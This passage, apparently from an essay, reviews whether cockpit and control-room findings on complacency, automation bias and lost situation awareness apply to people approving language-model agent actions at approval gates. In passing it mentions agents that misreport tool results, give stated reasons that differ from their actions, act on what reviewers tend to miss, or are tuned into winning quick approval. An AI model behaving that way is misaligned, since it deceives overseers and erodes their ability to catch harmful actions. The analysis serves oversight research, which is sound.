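# Do out-of-the-loop findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to human oversight of language-model agents?

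## The out-of-the-loop problem and approval gates on AI agents

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people supervising automation become less able to notice when it fails, understand the situation and take over. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined the problem since the 1980s, mainly in aircraft cockpits and in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. The people they studied had gone from operating the aircraft or plant themselves to watching a computer do it.

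People now supervise language-model agents in a similar way. These are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or other models. Some of those steps can delete files, spend money or make private data public, so developers build in approval gates, where the agent must stop until a person consents. A gate prevents harm only if that person recognises the harmful step and refuses it. Findings from cockpits and control rooms may not predict how often people do this, because approving a command is easier than catching a failing autopilot in some ways and harder in others.

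### The components of the problem

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four consequences of removing an operator from direct control: lapses of vigilance, over-trust in the computer, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill. The first two both amount to reduced monitoring, so the four consequences can be grouped into three.

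Reduced monitoring means that the person checks the machine less often or less carefully. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A refinery operator with good situation awareness sees the pressure rising on a gauge, understands that an outlet is blocked, and expects the relief valve to open soon. Lost skill matters once the person has to act, because someone who has not run the process by hand for months may know what is wrong and still make mistakes fixing it.

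Automation can also hide problems from its operators. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The jet then fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

Complacency is checking automation less than its reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, instead of checking the evidence oneself. A plant operator who stops looking at the gauges because the controller has run well all year is complacent. An operator who sees an odd reading but dismisses it because no alarm has sounded shows automation bias.

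The word "loop" causes some confusion here because it refers to two different things. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of an interdisciplinary seminar, includes human approval of an AI system's output under "human in the loop". Kaber and Endsley place the same job outside the loop, calling a person who accepts or rejects a computer's actions a "passive information processor". The first loop is the chain of authorisation, which cannot proceed without the reviewer at the approval gate. The second is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which the machine runs by itself, leaving the reviewer mostly outside it.

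### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale ranks systems by whether the person or the computer finds the options, selects one, approves it and starts it, and by what the computer tells the person. The list below paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter of a book on air traffic control.

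1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
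9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone.

In aviation, Level 5 is called management by consent, in which the automation may act only after the operator agrees. Level 6 is called management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects.

A single level of automation for a whole task doesn't show which parts of the work the machine does, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A machine can have a different level at each stage. Degree of automation means how much of a task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and its authority at each.

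*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) draws a cockpit example from the accident report on Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots chose the actions for the descent, and the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, helped carry them out. It worked at about level 7, meaning that it could change mode without the pilots' approval and the cockpit display showed the change. When the pilot pulled the thrust levers to idle, the autothrottle switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft lost speed and struck the seawall short of the runway.

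The process-plant example is a computer-based procedure in a nuclear control room, one of the cases in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010). The software reads plant data, works through the logic of the written procedure and recommends a course of action, so it covers the first three stages. It can also cover the fourth by executing a predefined series of steps and then stopping for the operator. O'Hara and colleagues call this "operation by consent", which corresponds to level 5. Of the older systems, this one is probably the closest to an agent with an approval gate.

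The National Research Council also distinguishes autonomy from authority. Autonomous automation carries out many operations after a single early input. Automation with authority can act in ways that the operator cannot override. The flight-envelope protection on the Airbus A320, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits, has a great deal of authority because pilots can override it only by switching off certain flight computers. An approval gate removes an agent's authority at one point but does not change its autonomy between gates.

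These scales are useful for describing an arrangement but may be much less useful for predicting what operators will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations in real ones.

### How an agent works, and where a gate can stand

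Suppose an engineer wants an agent to free up space on a server whose disk is nearly full. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Goal: the engineer types the request.
2. Plan: the model writes a sequence of steps, such as listing the largest folders, deleting old log files and confirming the free space.
3. Tool calls: the model writes a command, and the software around it runs the command and returns the output as text.
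4. Result check: the same model or another one compares the output with the aim of the step.
5. Replanning: the logs turn out to be small, so the model writes a new step, deleting a folder of database snapshots, and the process returns to the tool calls.

In orchestration, software or a model splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to models or tools, checks the results and replans. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe pipelines with separate planners, executors and evaluators, and warn that interactions among these parts can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. Agents also invent tools, call real ones with wrong parameters and misreport what a tool returned, and these errors spread through the later steps of a plan.

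A gate can stand at four places in this process.

| Position of the gate | What the reviewer consents to | Place on the classic scales |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan starts (plan approval) | The proposed sequence of steps | Level 5 for selecting actions, level 7 or higher for carrying them out |
| Before each action (action approval) | One command or tool call | Level 5 for carrying out every action |
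| Between replanning cycles (plan approval again) | The revised sequence, given the results so far | Level 5 for selecting actions at each revision, level 7 or higher in between |
| After the work | The finished result, before it takes effect | Level 7 or higher for the work, level 5 for its release |

The gate's position determines what the engineer sees. A gate on the initial plan would show only the deletion of old logs, because the snapshots enter on replanning. Action approval would show the command that deletes the snapshots, but in a run of harmless commands that list folders and measure their size. A gate between cycles would show the deletion of the snapshots as a new step, with the agent's reason for it. A gate after the work would be too late, because the snapshots would already be gone. A final gate makes sense only where the result stays in draft until someone accepts it, as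 when a change to a program waits for a colleague to merge it. A report of deletions already made is level 7, which is notification rather than a gate.

Developers can also let an agent run routine commands freely and make it stop only at risky ones. This closely matches what O'Hara and colleagues call "operation by exception" in their nuclear scheme, where the automation does everything until specified circumstances arise, and operators must then approve the critical decisions. Aviation's "management by exception" is different. Its equivalent for agents is a user watching a stream of commands scroll past, with a stop button to press.

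Because Level 5 is the middle of the scale, a gated agent can look less automated than it is. By the time it requests approval, the agent has gathered the information, interpreted it and chosen what to do. Unless the engineer checks the server directly, everything they know about the disk comes from the agent. An operator who responds to an alarm by reading the gauges does far more of the task themselves.

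### What the reviewer has to do

An approval gate stops a harmful step only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong, understands what the step would do, is willing to refuse, and refuses in time.

A reviewer can notice a problem without understanding it. An engineer, for example, may feel uneasy about a long command and have no idea what it deletes. Endsley, in slides on automation and situation awareness, likewise divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting a failure and working out the state of the system. Willingness to refuse is a separate matter, partly because the reviewer is often also the user. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same person has a job to finish with the agent's help and a duty to check the agent, and each refusal delays the job. Timing matters least at a gate where the agent waits for approval, but even there, a refusal at step nine does not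 undo the damage from step four.

Langer and colleagues give a similar list of what an overseer needs: access to the relevant facts, the power to intervene, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

An approval gate stops a harmful request only if all four conditions hold, so it can fail often even when each condition usually holds. If a reviewer meets each condition nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones hold, the reviewer stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of harmful requests. The miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, is then about 34%, counting a refusal that comes too late as an approval. The amount of harm also depends on the base rate, the share of requests reaching the reviewer that are harmful.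 With a base rate of one in 1,000 and 50 requests a day, a harmful request arrives about every 20 working days and gets through about every 59. These numbers are only illustrative, but assessing a real gate requires both rates, because the miss rate alone doesn't show how often harmful requests get through.

### Why approval differs from takeover

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Approving an agent's commands is a different job from taking over a machine. In the classic takeover task, a pilot watches an aircraft that flies itself until something fails without warning. The pilot then has to detect the failure, diagnose it and fly by hand while the aircraft keeps moving. Sheridan warns that this can take people much longer than system designers expect.

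An approval gate has several advantages. The agent stops and displays a request, so the reviewer knows exactly when to look. The reviewer can usually take as long as the question needs, and clicking "no" requires no manual skill.

Other differences count against the approval gate. The reviewer has to judge an action before it happens, so the decision depends heavily on anticipation, the last part of situation awareness. A failing engine produces signs that do not depend on the autopilot, such as a falling speed reading. A harmful command may look just like the harmless ones before it, and the explanation next to it comes from the agent that proposed it. A pilot may also go years without a serious failure, while a reviewer may answer dozens of requests in a day, nearly all of which should be approved. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users stop paying close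 attention to what they approve.

After a reviewer refuses an agent's action, someone still has to write a better instruction or do the work by hand, and the old problem of lost skill returns.

### Three senses of transfer

A finding about operators in cockpits and control rooms can transfer to reviewers of agents in three ways. The outcome transfers if reviewers miss harmful requests much as operators missed failures. The cause transfers if they miss them for the same reason, such as complacency after a long run of good requests. The remedy transfers if a measure that helped operators, such as leaving them part of the task to do, also helps reviewers. A finding may transfer in one way but not another, so all evidence, from laboratory tasks to incident reports, needs a separate judgement for each of the three.

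Suppose that engineers approve harmful commands about as often as plant operators overlook faults, but the operators have stopped looking, while the engineers look carefully at commands they cannot understand. The failure rates would be similar but the causes would differ, so shorter shifts might help the operators but would do little for the engineers, who need a reliable account of what the command will do.

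## What the theories predict for agents that plan in language

A finding about operators is more likely to hold for people who review agents if its cause is also present when they approve an agent's actions. Human-factors researchers disagree about what causes out-of-the-loop problems. Some point to the limits of attention, and some to what people lose when they stop making decisions themselves. Others argue that operators who seldom check a reliable machine are behaving sensibly. Each explanation applies only under certain conditions, and agents meet only some of them.

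### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs need knowledge that people gain by controlling the process themselves.

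Operators who run a process by hand keep a picture of it in their heads, including what it will do next and what they plan to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring has no such picture when an alarm sounds, and may have to act on very little information. Someone approving an agent's fortieth command is in a similar position, but usually has a log of the earlier commands and their outputs, and can rebuild the picture by reading it if they have the time and are willing to.

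Bainbridge wrote, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) calls perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes even less reading than copying a number.

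A machine that outperforms its operator is also hard to check. If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that where people must monitor the details, the computer has to make decisions using methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that writes out its steps in English and then waits seems to meet much of this requirement, provided that its written steps match what it does.

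In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge made the right remedy depend on how fast the process changes, how often the automation fails and how much a shutdown costs, among other things. A plant that is simple and cheap to stop should stop automatically, while an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. She ends the paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The ironies are therefore strongest where the process keeps changing while the operator catches up, and weaker for an agent that pauses until a person approves its next step.

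### From active to passive processing

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, traces out-of-the-loop accidents to a loss of situation awareness, which comes from poor displays, vigilance and complacency problems, and a loss of cognitive engagement. The last of these goes back to a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris, who argued that people shift from active to passive processing when a machine takes over their decisions. Choosing an action requires working out what is going on and what each option would do, but someone who receives a finished choice can take in the same information without doing that work. If this is right, a reviewer could read every line of a plan attentively and still understand the situation less well than if they had written the plan.

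Bainbridge also worried that operators might learn little from a display so clear that they need not think about it, because people remember information better the more they process its meaning. A fluent plan in plain English may have the same effect.

This account applies only when the machine selects the action and the supervisor needs an understanding that comes mainly from selecting actions oneself. The first condition nearly always holds for agents, but the second depends on the decision under review. A reviewer can refuse to let an agent delete a folder called "customer-backups" with little understanding of the last hour's work, while judging step 30 of a database migration may depend on understanding all 29 steps before it. On this account, a possible remedy is to have the reviewer make some of the selections. One of the proposals from Mitchell and colleagues is a version of this,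 in which users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

Endsley generalises the problem into an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. Applied to agents, this predicts that people will get worse at reviewing requests as the agents improve. The agent and reviewer together could still become safer. Suppose an improved agent makes one harmful request in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. Harmful requests that get through would fall from one in 10,000 of all requests to one in 20,000. But the reviewer would now stop only half of the harmful requests, so anyone still relying on review to stop nine in ten would be wrong.

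### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They shift attention from the automated task, which seems to run itself, to the manual ones, which won't get done without them. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. Automation bias similarly arises when people give too little attention to evidence against the machine's advice.

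An approval gate only partly changes these conditions. A pilot can neglect a gauge for an hour without anything happening, but if a reviewer ignores a request, the agent stops. The reviewer therefore has to respond, but may click while still thinking about an email. On this account, reviewers should miss more when they have more other work, and a person with nothing else to do should perform much better.

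Young and Stanton's theory in *Attention and automation* implies the opposite. They propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a reduced workload, so someone with too little to do has less attention available when trouble comes. An engineer who spends the afternoon waiting for a slow agent might then review its work less well than a moderately busy engineer would. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* (2026), expects both overload and underload among overseers of AI, sometimes on the same day. Some will have more output than they can verify, and others will have so little to do that they stop paying attention. Reducing the workload could help the first group but would make things worse for the second.

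### Checking as rational sampling

The psychologist Neville Moray doubted that operators were at fault for rarely checking a reliable machine. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a 2000 paper in which Moray and Inagaki object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor design. Moray proposed comparing how often an operator checks with how often an ideal monitor would, and calling the operator complacent only if they check less often. An ideal monitor with other work to do checks a reliable machine only occasionally, and so misses some failures without having made a mistake.

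A simplified version of the reasoning shows what it means for a gate. Checking a request is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the harm, *L* the loss if the harm goes ahead and *c* the cost of checking. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a check catches 90% of them and each check takes a minute, then checking pays only when the harm would cost more than about 1,100 minutes, or 18 and a half hours of work. A bad edit to a draft costs far less than that, and the loss of a company's customer database costs far more. A sensible reviewer would therefore wave through the edits and read the deletions closely, which is also an argument for not putting a gate on the edits in the first place.

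Whether real operators check too little depends on which costs the model includes. *A sampling model to ascertain automation-induced complacency in multi-task environments* calculates the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. That strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. In data from an earlier experiment, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability had the more costly monitoring pattern. Moray's argument therefore shows that infrequent checking can be rational, but doesn't settle whether it was in a given case.

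Reviewers also learn from their checks. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) formally models a monitor who chooses how closely to watch for infractions, where watching uses resources. Catching an infraction proves that the world is in the bad state, and catching none lowers the monitor's suspicion. How quickly suspicion should fall depends partly on how closely the monitor was watching.

Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that an agent is harmless or that 1% of its requests are harmful. After carefully reading 200 requests, with a 90% chance of catching any harmful one, and finding nothing, the reviewer should put the chance of the worse agent at about 14%. If the reviewer read only a random tenth of them, it should still be about 46%. Approving requests unread provides almost no evidence about the agent, except that nothing has visibly broken yet. Yet a reviewer who wasn't reading may find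 a long quiet run just as reassuring as one who read every request. The model also includes a short-sighted monitor, who ignores the value of the information gained by looking and so checks less than an optimal monitor would. A reviewer who considers only whether a request is likely to be harmful will check too little for the same reason, especially with a new agent.

### Do agents meet the conditions?

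The table compares the features of each setting on which these accounts depend.

| Condition | Process plant | Cockpit | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor monitors | Continuous physical state, such as pressure and temperature | Continuous physical state, such as speed and height | Discrete text: plans, commands and their outputs |
| Procedures | Mostly fixed in advance | Mostly fixed in advance | New for each goal, and often revised during the work |
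| Time pressure | Seconds to many minutes, depending on the process | Often seconds or minutes, because the aircraft keeps moving | None from the agent while it waits, though deadlines may create some |
| Ability to pause, test and undo | Some plants are cheap to shut down and others are not | No pause in flight, and little chance to undo | Easy to pause; testing and undoing are easy on copies and hard on live systems |
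| Number of decisions | Few interventions when automation works well | Few takeovers | Possibly dozens of approvals a day |
| Legibility of the plan | Known control rules, but instruments can mislead | Modes appear on displays, but crews can misunderstand them | Plain language, but often long, and the stated reasons may be wrong |
| Whether faults are indifferent to the observer | Yes | Yes | Usually, but an agent may act on what reviewers tend to miss |

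The ability to wait and undo is the best reason to expect gates on agents to work better than the old findings suggest. A programmer can let an agent work on a copy of the code, run the tests, read a list of the changed lines and discard the copy if anything looks wrong, whereas a pilot cannot undo a landing. Zhu and Cai (2026) suggest in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that operates an account by looking at the screen. They also consider structured tool calls the most legible actions, because each call names an operation and its inputs, so software can check it before it runs.

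These advantages depend on what the agent is connected to. Zhu and Cai point out that a short call may affect a live bank or hospital, while an elaborate simulated world can be reset. An agent can also move from one kind of environment to the other between two commands. Nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it, and restoring a database from last night's copy loses every change made since. Gates are most reliable on work that would be easy to repair anyway. Irreversible steps are the most like those in a cockpit, because the reviewer cannot rely on a second attempt.

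People who supervise language-model agents also face time pressure. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, grants that a plant operator may have only seconds to act and that an office worker supervising agents usually has longer. But companies buy agents to work faster than people, and a person who checks everything at a human pace removes much of that gain. Managers may then expect reviewers to understand work much faster than they could have produced it. Because the employer creates this pressure, it can remove it by accepting slower work, an option an airline doesn't have when physics limits a pilot's time to respond.

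Plans written in language are easier to read than the internal logic of an autopilot, but they can still be hard to review. Friedrichsen describes plans of 50 or 100 lines, sometimes several hundred, all written in the same confident tone, with an occasional serious error deep inside. Because most of the plans are fine, Friedrichsen calls this probably the worst possible interface for someone whose job is to catch rare errors.

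Instruments can also mislead the people who rely on them. Hallsworth recalls that faulty level indicators misled operators before the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005, and that at Three Mile Island an indicator showed a valve closed when it was stuck open. Experienced supervisors know this can happen and notice when readings don't fit together. Hallsworth thinks language models add a fluent account of their own reliability. A model that hedges and seems to check itself can sound like a second supervisor, so the human supervisor may relax the suspicion that makes their oversight useful. A reviewer can guard against this by giving more weight to evidence that the model did not write, such as a test result or the list of files a command would delete.

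The half-hour limit on vigilance applies well to management by exception but poorly to a gate, because at a gate the agent signals when to look. The accounts based on attention and rational sampling carry over almost unchanged, since they require only that the machine be reliable and that the person have other demands on their time. The shift to passive processing probably carries over too, most strongly in long tasks.

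### Why rare harm pulls reviewers towards approval

Signal-detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, describes a reviewer by their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell harmful requests from safe ones, and their threshold, which is how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it.

If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful requests and 5% of safe ones will mostly stop safe ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the reviewer stops 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 500 of the 9,990 safe ones. Only 9 of the roughly 509 stopped requests are harmful, or about 1 in 57.

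At 50 requests a day, this reviewer refuses two or three a day, and about one refusal a month is correct. Each wrong refusal immediately and visibly stops the work, and someone has to find out that nothing was wrong. A harmful request gets through only about once in 200 working days, and the damage may not show up until much later. The reviewer's decisions are right about 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for someone who approved everything without reading it.

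The natural response is to become harder to alarm. In signal-detection theory, the best rule is to refuse when

evidence ratio > (odds that a request is safe) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a miss)

The evidence ratio is the probability that a harmful request would look like the one under review, divided by the probability that a safe request would. Here the odds that a request is safe are 999 to 1. The standard version of the model assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for safe requests and another of equal width for harmful ones. In that version, the reviewer above refuses once the evidence ratio reaches about 1.7. That threshold is optimal only if approving a harmful request is about 590 times as bad as refusing a safe one.

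Suppose that after months of false alarms, the reviewer acts as if a miss were only 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The best threshold then rises to an evidence ratio of about 20. With the same sensitivity, wrong refusals fall from about 50 per 1,000 requests to about 6, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 33%. People searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, tend to shift their thresholds in this direction.

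This drift can happen without laziness or fatigue. It may even be rational for the reviewer, who bears the delay from each wrong refusal, while the company or its customers would bear most of the loss from a deleted database. Telling reviewers to be more careful lowers their threshold for refusing, probably only for a while, and brings back the false alarms. Showing them exactly what a command would change improves their sensitivity, so they can stop more harmful requests without refusing more safe ones.

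Increasing the share of harmful requests among those the reviewer sees also helps. Suppose software clears 950 of every 1,000 requests automatically and sends the reviewer the other 50, including the one harmful request. The same reviewer, still refusing 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, would then be right in about 1 refusal in 4. However, the reviewer would never see a harmful request that the software cleared by mistake.

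### The dispute over levels of automation

Endsley's conundrum and much of the experimental literature depend on the assumption that automation comes in amounts, so that researchers can say what happens when there is more of it. Some researchers reject that assumption. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized the practice of dividing work between people and machines by listing what each is better at. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation changes the work people do, often in ways that no list of functions would show, rather than simply removing a portion of it. They said designers should ask how people and machines will coordinate.

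Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argued that autonomy has more than one dimension, because a machine's ability to manage without help is separate from its freedom from outside control. A single scale has no good way to rank an expert coding agent that needs permission for every command against a weak agent with an administrator's password. Zhu and Cai similarly write that, for current agents, a single ladder of autonomy hides the variables that matter most for usefulness and risk. They separate an agent's authority from how long its tasks last and how directly its actions affect the world.

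Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered Dekker and Woods in 2008. They wrote that the critics had misdescribed their framework of stages and levels, and that many experiments supported concepts such as situation awareness and trust. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had themselves said in 2000 that automation changes people's work. Defenders of the framework can also cite what Wickens calls the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves routine performance but makes the outcome worse when something unusual happens. If that pattern holds across many tasks, the amount of automation must be a meaningful quantity.

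For approval gates, the critics have the stronger argument about prediction. A gate on each command is Level 5 whether the agent is editing a disposable copy or moving money, and whether the reviewer sees one request an hour or one a minute. The accounts above imply that these differences matter a great deal.

### Whether agents wear down their own overseers

Mitchell and colleagues hold that the old problem applies to agents with extra force, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

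1. An agent produces reasoning text, tool choices and revised plans faster than a user can review them.
2. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as treating the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. Because they do less analysis themselves, they lose some of the skill and judgement that reviewing requires.
4. If developers then train or tune agents on users' approvals, they may favour agents whose confident, easily skimmed plans win quick approval, which makes the next round of review worse.

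The early steps are better supported. Researchers have observed experienced developers using the shortcuts in step 2. The evidence for step 3 is mostly self-reports and findings from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study is weak evidence about reviewers, because writing an essay with AI differs from judging a command. Step 4 is a hypothesis about how companies use approval data. It would be wrong if they checked approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But if the loop does occur, agents will be worse than the old systems in one respect, because autopilots never adapted to the habits of inattentive pilots.

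Endsley reaches a similar conclusion through five "ironies" of AI. The first, that AI was still not very intelligent, described the chatbots of early 2023 and has dated badly. The other four do not depend on weak models, and several become more serious as models improve:

- The more adaptive the AI, the harder it is for people to understand how it works, particularly if it changes after they have learned its habits.
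- The more capable the AI, the less people compensate for its weaknesses, partly because they are poor judges of their own situation awareness. A review of 37 studies found only a very weak relation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were.
- The more intelligent the AI, the more obscure its limits and biases. People also tend to start from its recommendation and look for reasons to agree.
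- The more natural its language, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it, because smooth prose leaves out cues such as the source and age of the information.

The point about language is the most specific to agents, and it applies better to some parts of a request than to others. An agent's summary of a plan can easily obscure where its facts came from, but the command itself names a particular file or account. A reviewer who understands the command can check it without trusting the summary, while one who cannot read commands has to rely on the summary.

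The opposing argument is that agents differ too much from aircraft and plants for the old results to apply. Reviewers who can look things up or ask a colleague before they answer resemble the unhurried problem solvers whom Bainbridge admired. People may also learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a plan with many steps. This is a fair reply to the search engine comparison, but it does less to show that reviewers resemble pilots taking over a moving aircraft.

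The argument that overseeing language-model agents differs from overseeing cockpits and control rooms is convincing for takeover but much less so for approval. An agent that waits for approval gives reviewers time to think but no reason to use it on the thousandth request when the previous 999 were harmless. Reversibility helps only if someone discovers the harm while it can still be undone. The two positions also predict different results for an expert reviewer who has plenty of time, no other work and fairly frequent harmful requests. If misses come mainly from inattention and the rarity of harm, this reviewer should catch nearly all of these requests. If misses come from passive processing or persuasive prose, many harmful requests will still get through, and a company could not fix its approval process just by giving reviewers more time.

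## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and takeover

In a laboratory, researchers can make automation fail at a moment they choose and count how many people notice. They can also change one feature of the automation at a time, which helps separate causes that occur together in a real cockpit. Most participants have been students working on a simulated control panel with at most a few hours of training.

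### Missing a failure while busy with something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the experiment, 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment of the same design in more detail.

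Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for them. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. Normally the computer detected a fault, lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the straying pointer and press a key.

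For some participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The alternating group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant group caught far fewer. When the computer stopped detecting faults for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

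Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. This is good evidence that complacency depends on competing tasks. It fits less well with Young and Stanton's theory that attention shrinks when people have little to do, although half-hour sessions can't show what happens over several hours of inactivity.

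People whose computer had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it left them two faults per block or seven. If they missed faults only because faults were rare, those with seven should have done better, although the subgroups were small and a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when a machine behaves consistently, people form a view of it early and stop revising it. An agent of uneven quality might therefore keep its reviewers more alert than a uniformly good one.

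For language-model agents, the closest match is the period between approval requests. A user who answers email while an agent runs routine commands without asking permission is in much the same position as someone steering with a joystick while a green light stays on.

### Taking back a decision

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, the origin of the passive-processing account, used an expert system to automate a navigation decision. Participants had different levels of control over the system, which then failed. How much situation awareness they lost depended on their level of control, and those with low awareness took longer to make decisions on their own after the failure.

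Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that the group with a "consensual" expert system had the greatest loss in that experiment. They compare that system to their own aid, which acts once the user confirms the plan (management by consent). But the experiment measured how quickly people made decisions after the system became unavailable. The result is therefore relevant to an engineer whose agent crashes halfway through a database migration, but much less relevant to one reading an agent's bad command.

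If losing control causes the problem, leaving people part of the task should help. Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and there were always too many to eliminate. Each of ten levels of automation divided four jobs differently between person and computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out.

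Kaber and Endsley report that each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, control went back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the situation.

Automating only the execution of actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. Performance was worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This result depends partly on the measure, because one of the joint arrangements was among the best at keeping boxes from reaching the centre.

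Situation awareness was higher when the computer made the selection or shared in it, which is the opposite of what the passive-processing account predicts. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to selection taking up time that people needed for watching the boxes. An agent that waits for approval lets users choose without falling behind on monitoring, so the finding is a poor reason to let agents make more of the choices. The poor result for joint option generation may also depend on time pressure, since discussing a plan does little harm when nothing is moving. If that result does apply to agents, it is a reason to have users write down their own view before they see the agent's plan, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, rather than draft a plan with the agent.

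### Eighteen experiments combined

Wickens's trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when automation fails is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* tested the effect using 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation.

The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work lowest. A system ranked above another if it covered a later stage of the work, had more authority within the same stage, or both. None of the experiments compared a system that covered more stages with one that had more authority, so the researchers never had to decide which counted as more automation.

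Few of the original papers reported the sizes of their effects, so the researchers ranked the results too. Two conditions received different ranks if the difference between them was statistically significant, and tied ranks if it was not. Kendall's tau then measures how well the two rankings agree:

τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ √(*A* × *P*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition had the higher score, and *D* is the number in which it had the lower score. *A* is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *P* is the number that differ in score. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and 0 if there is no overall relation.

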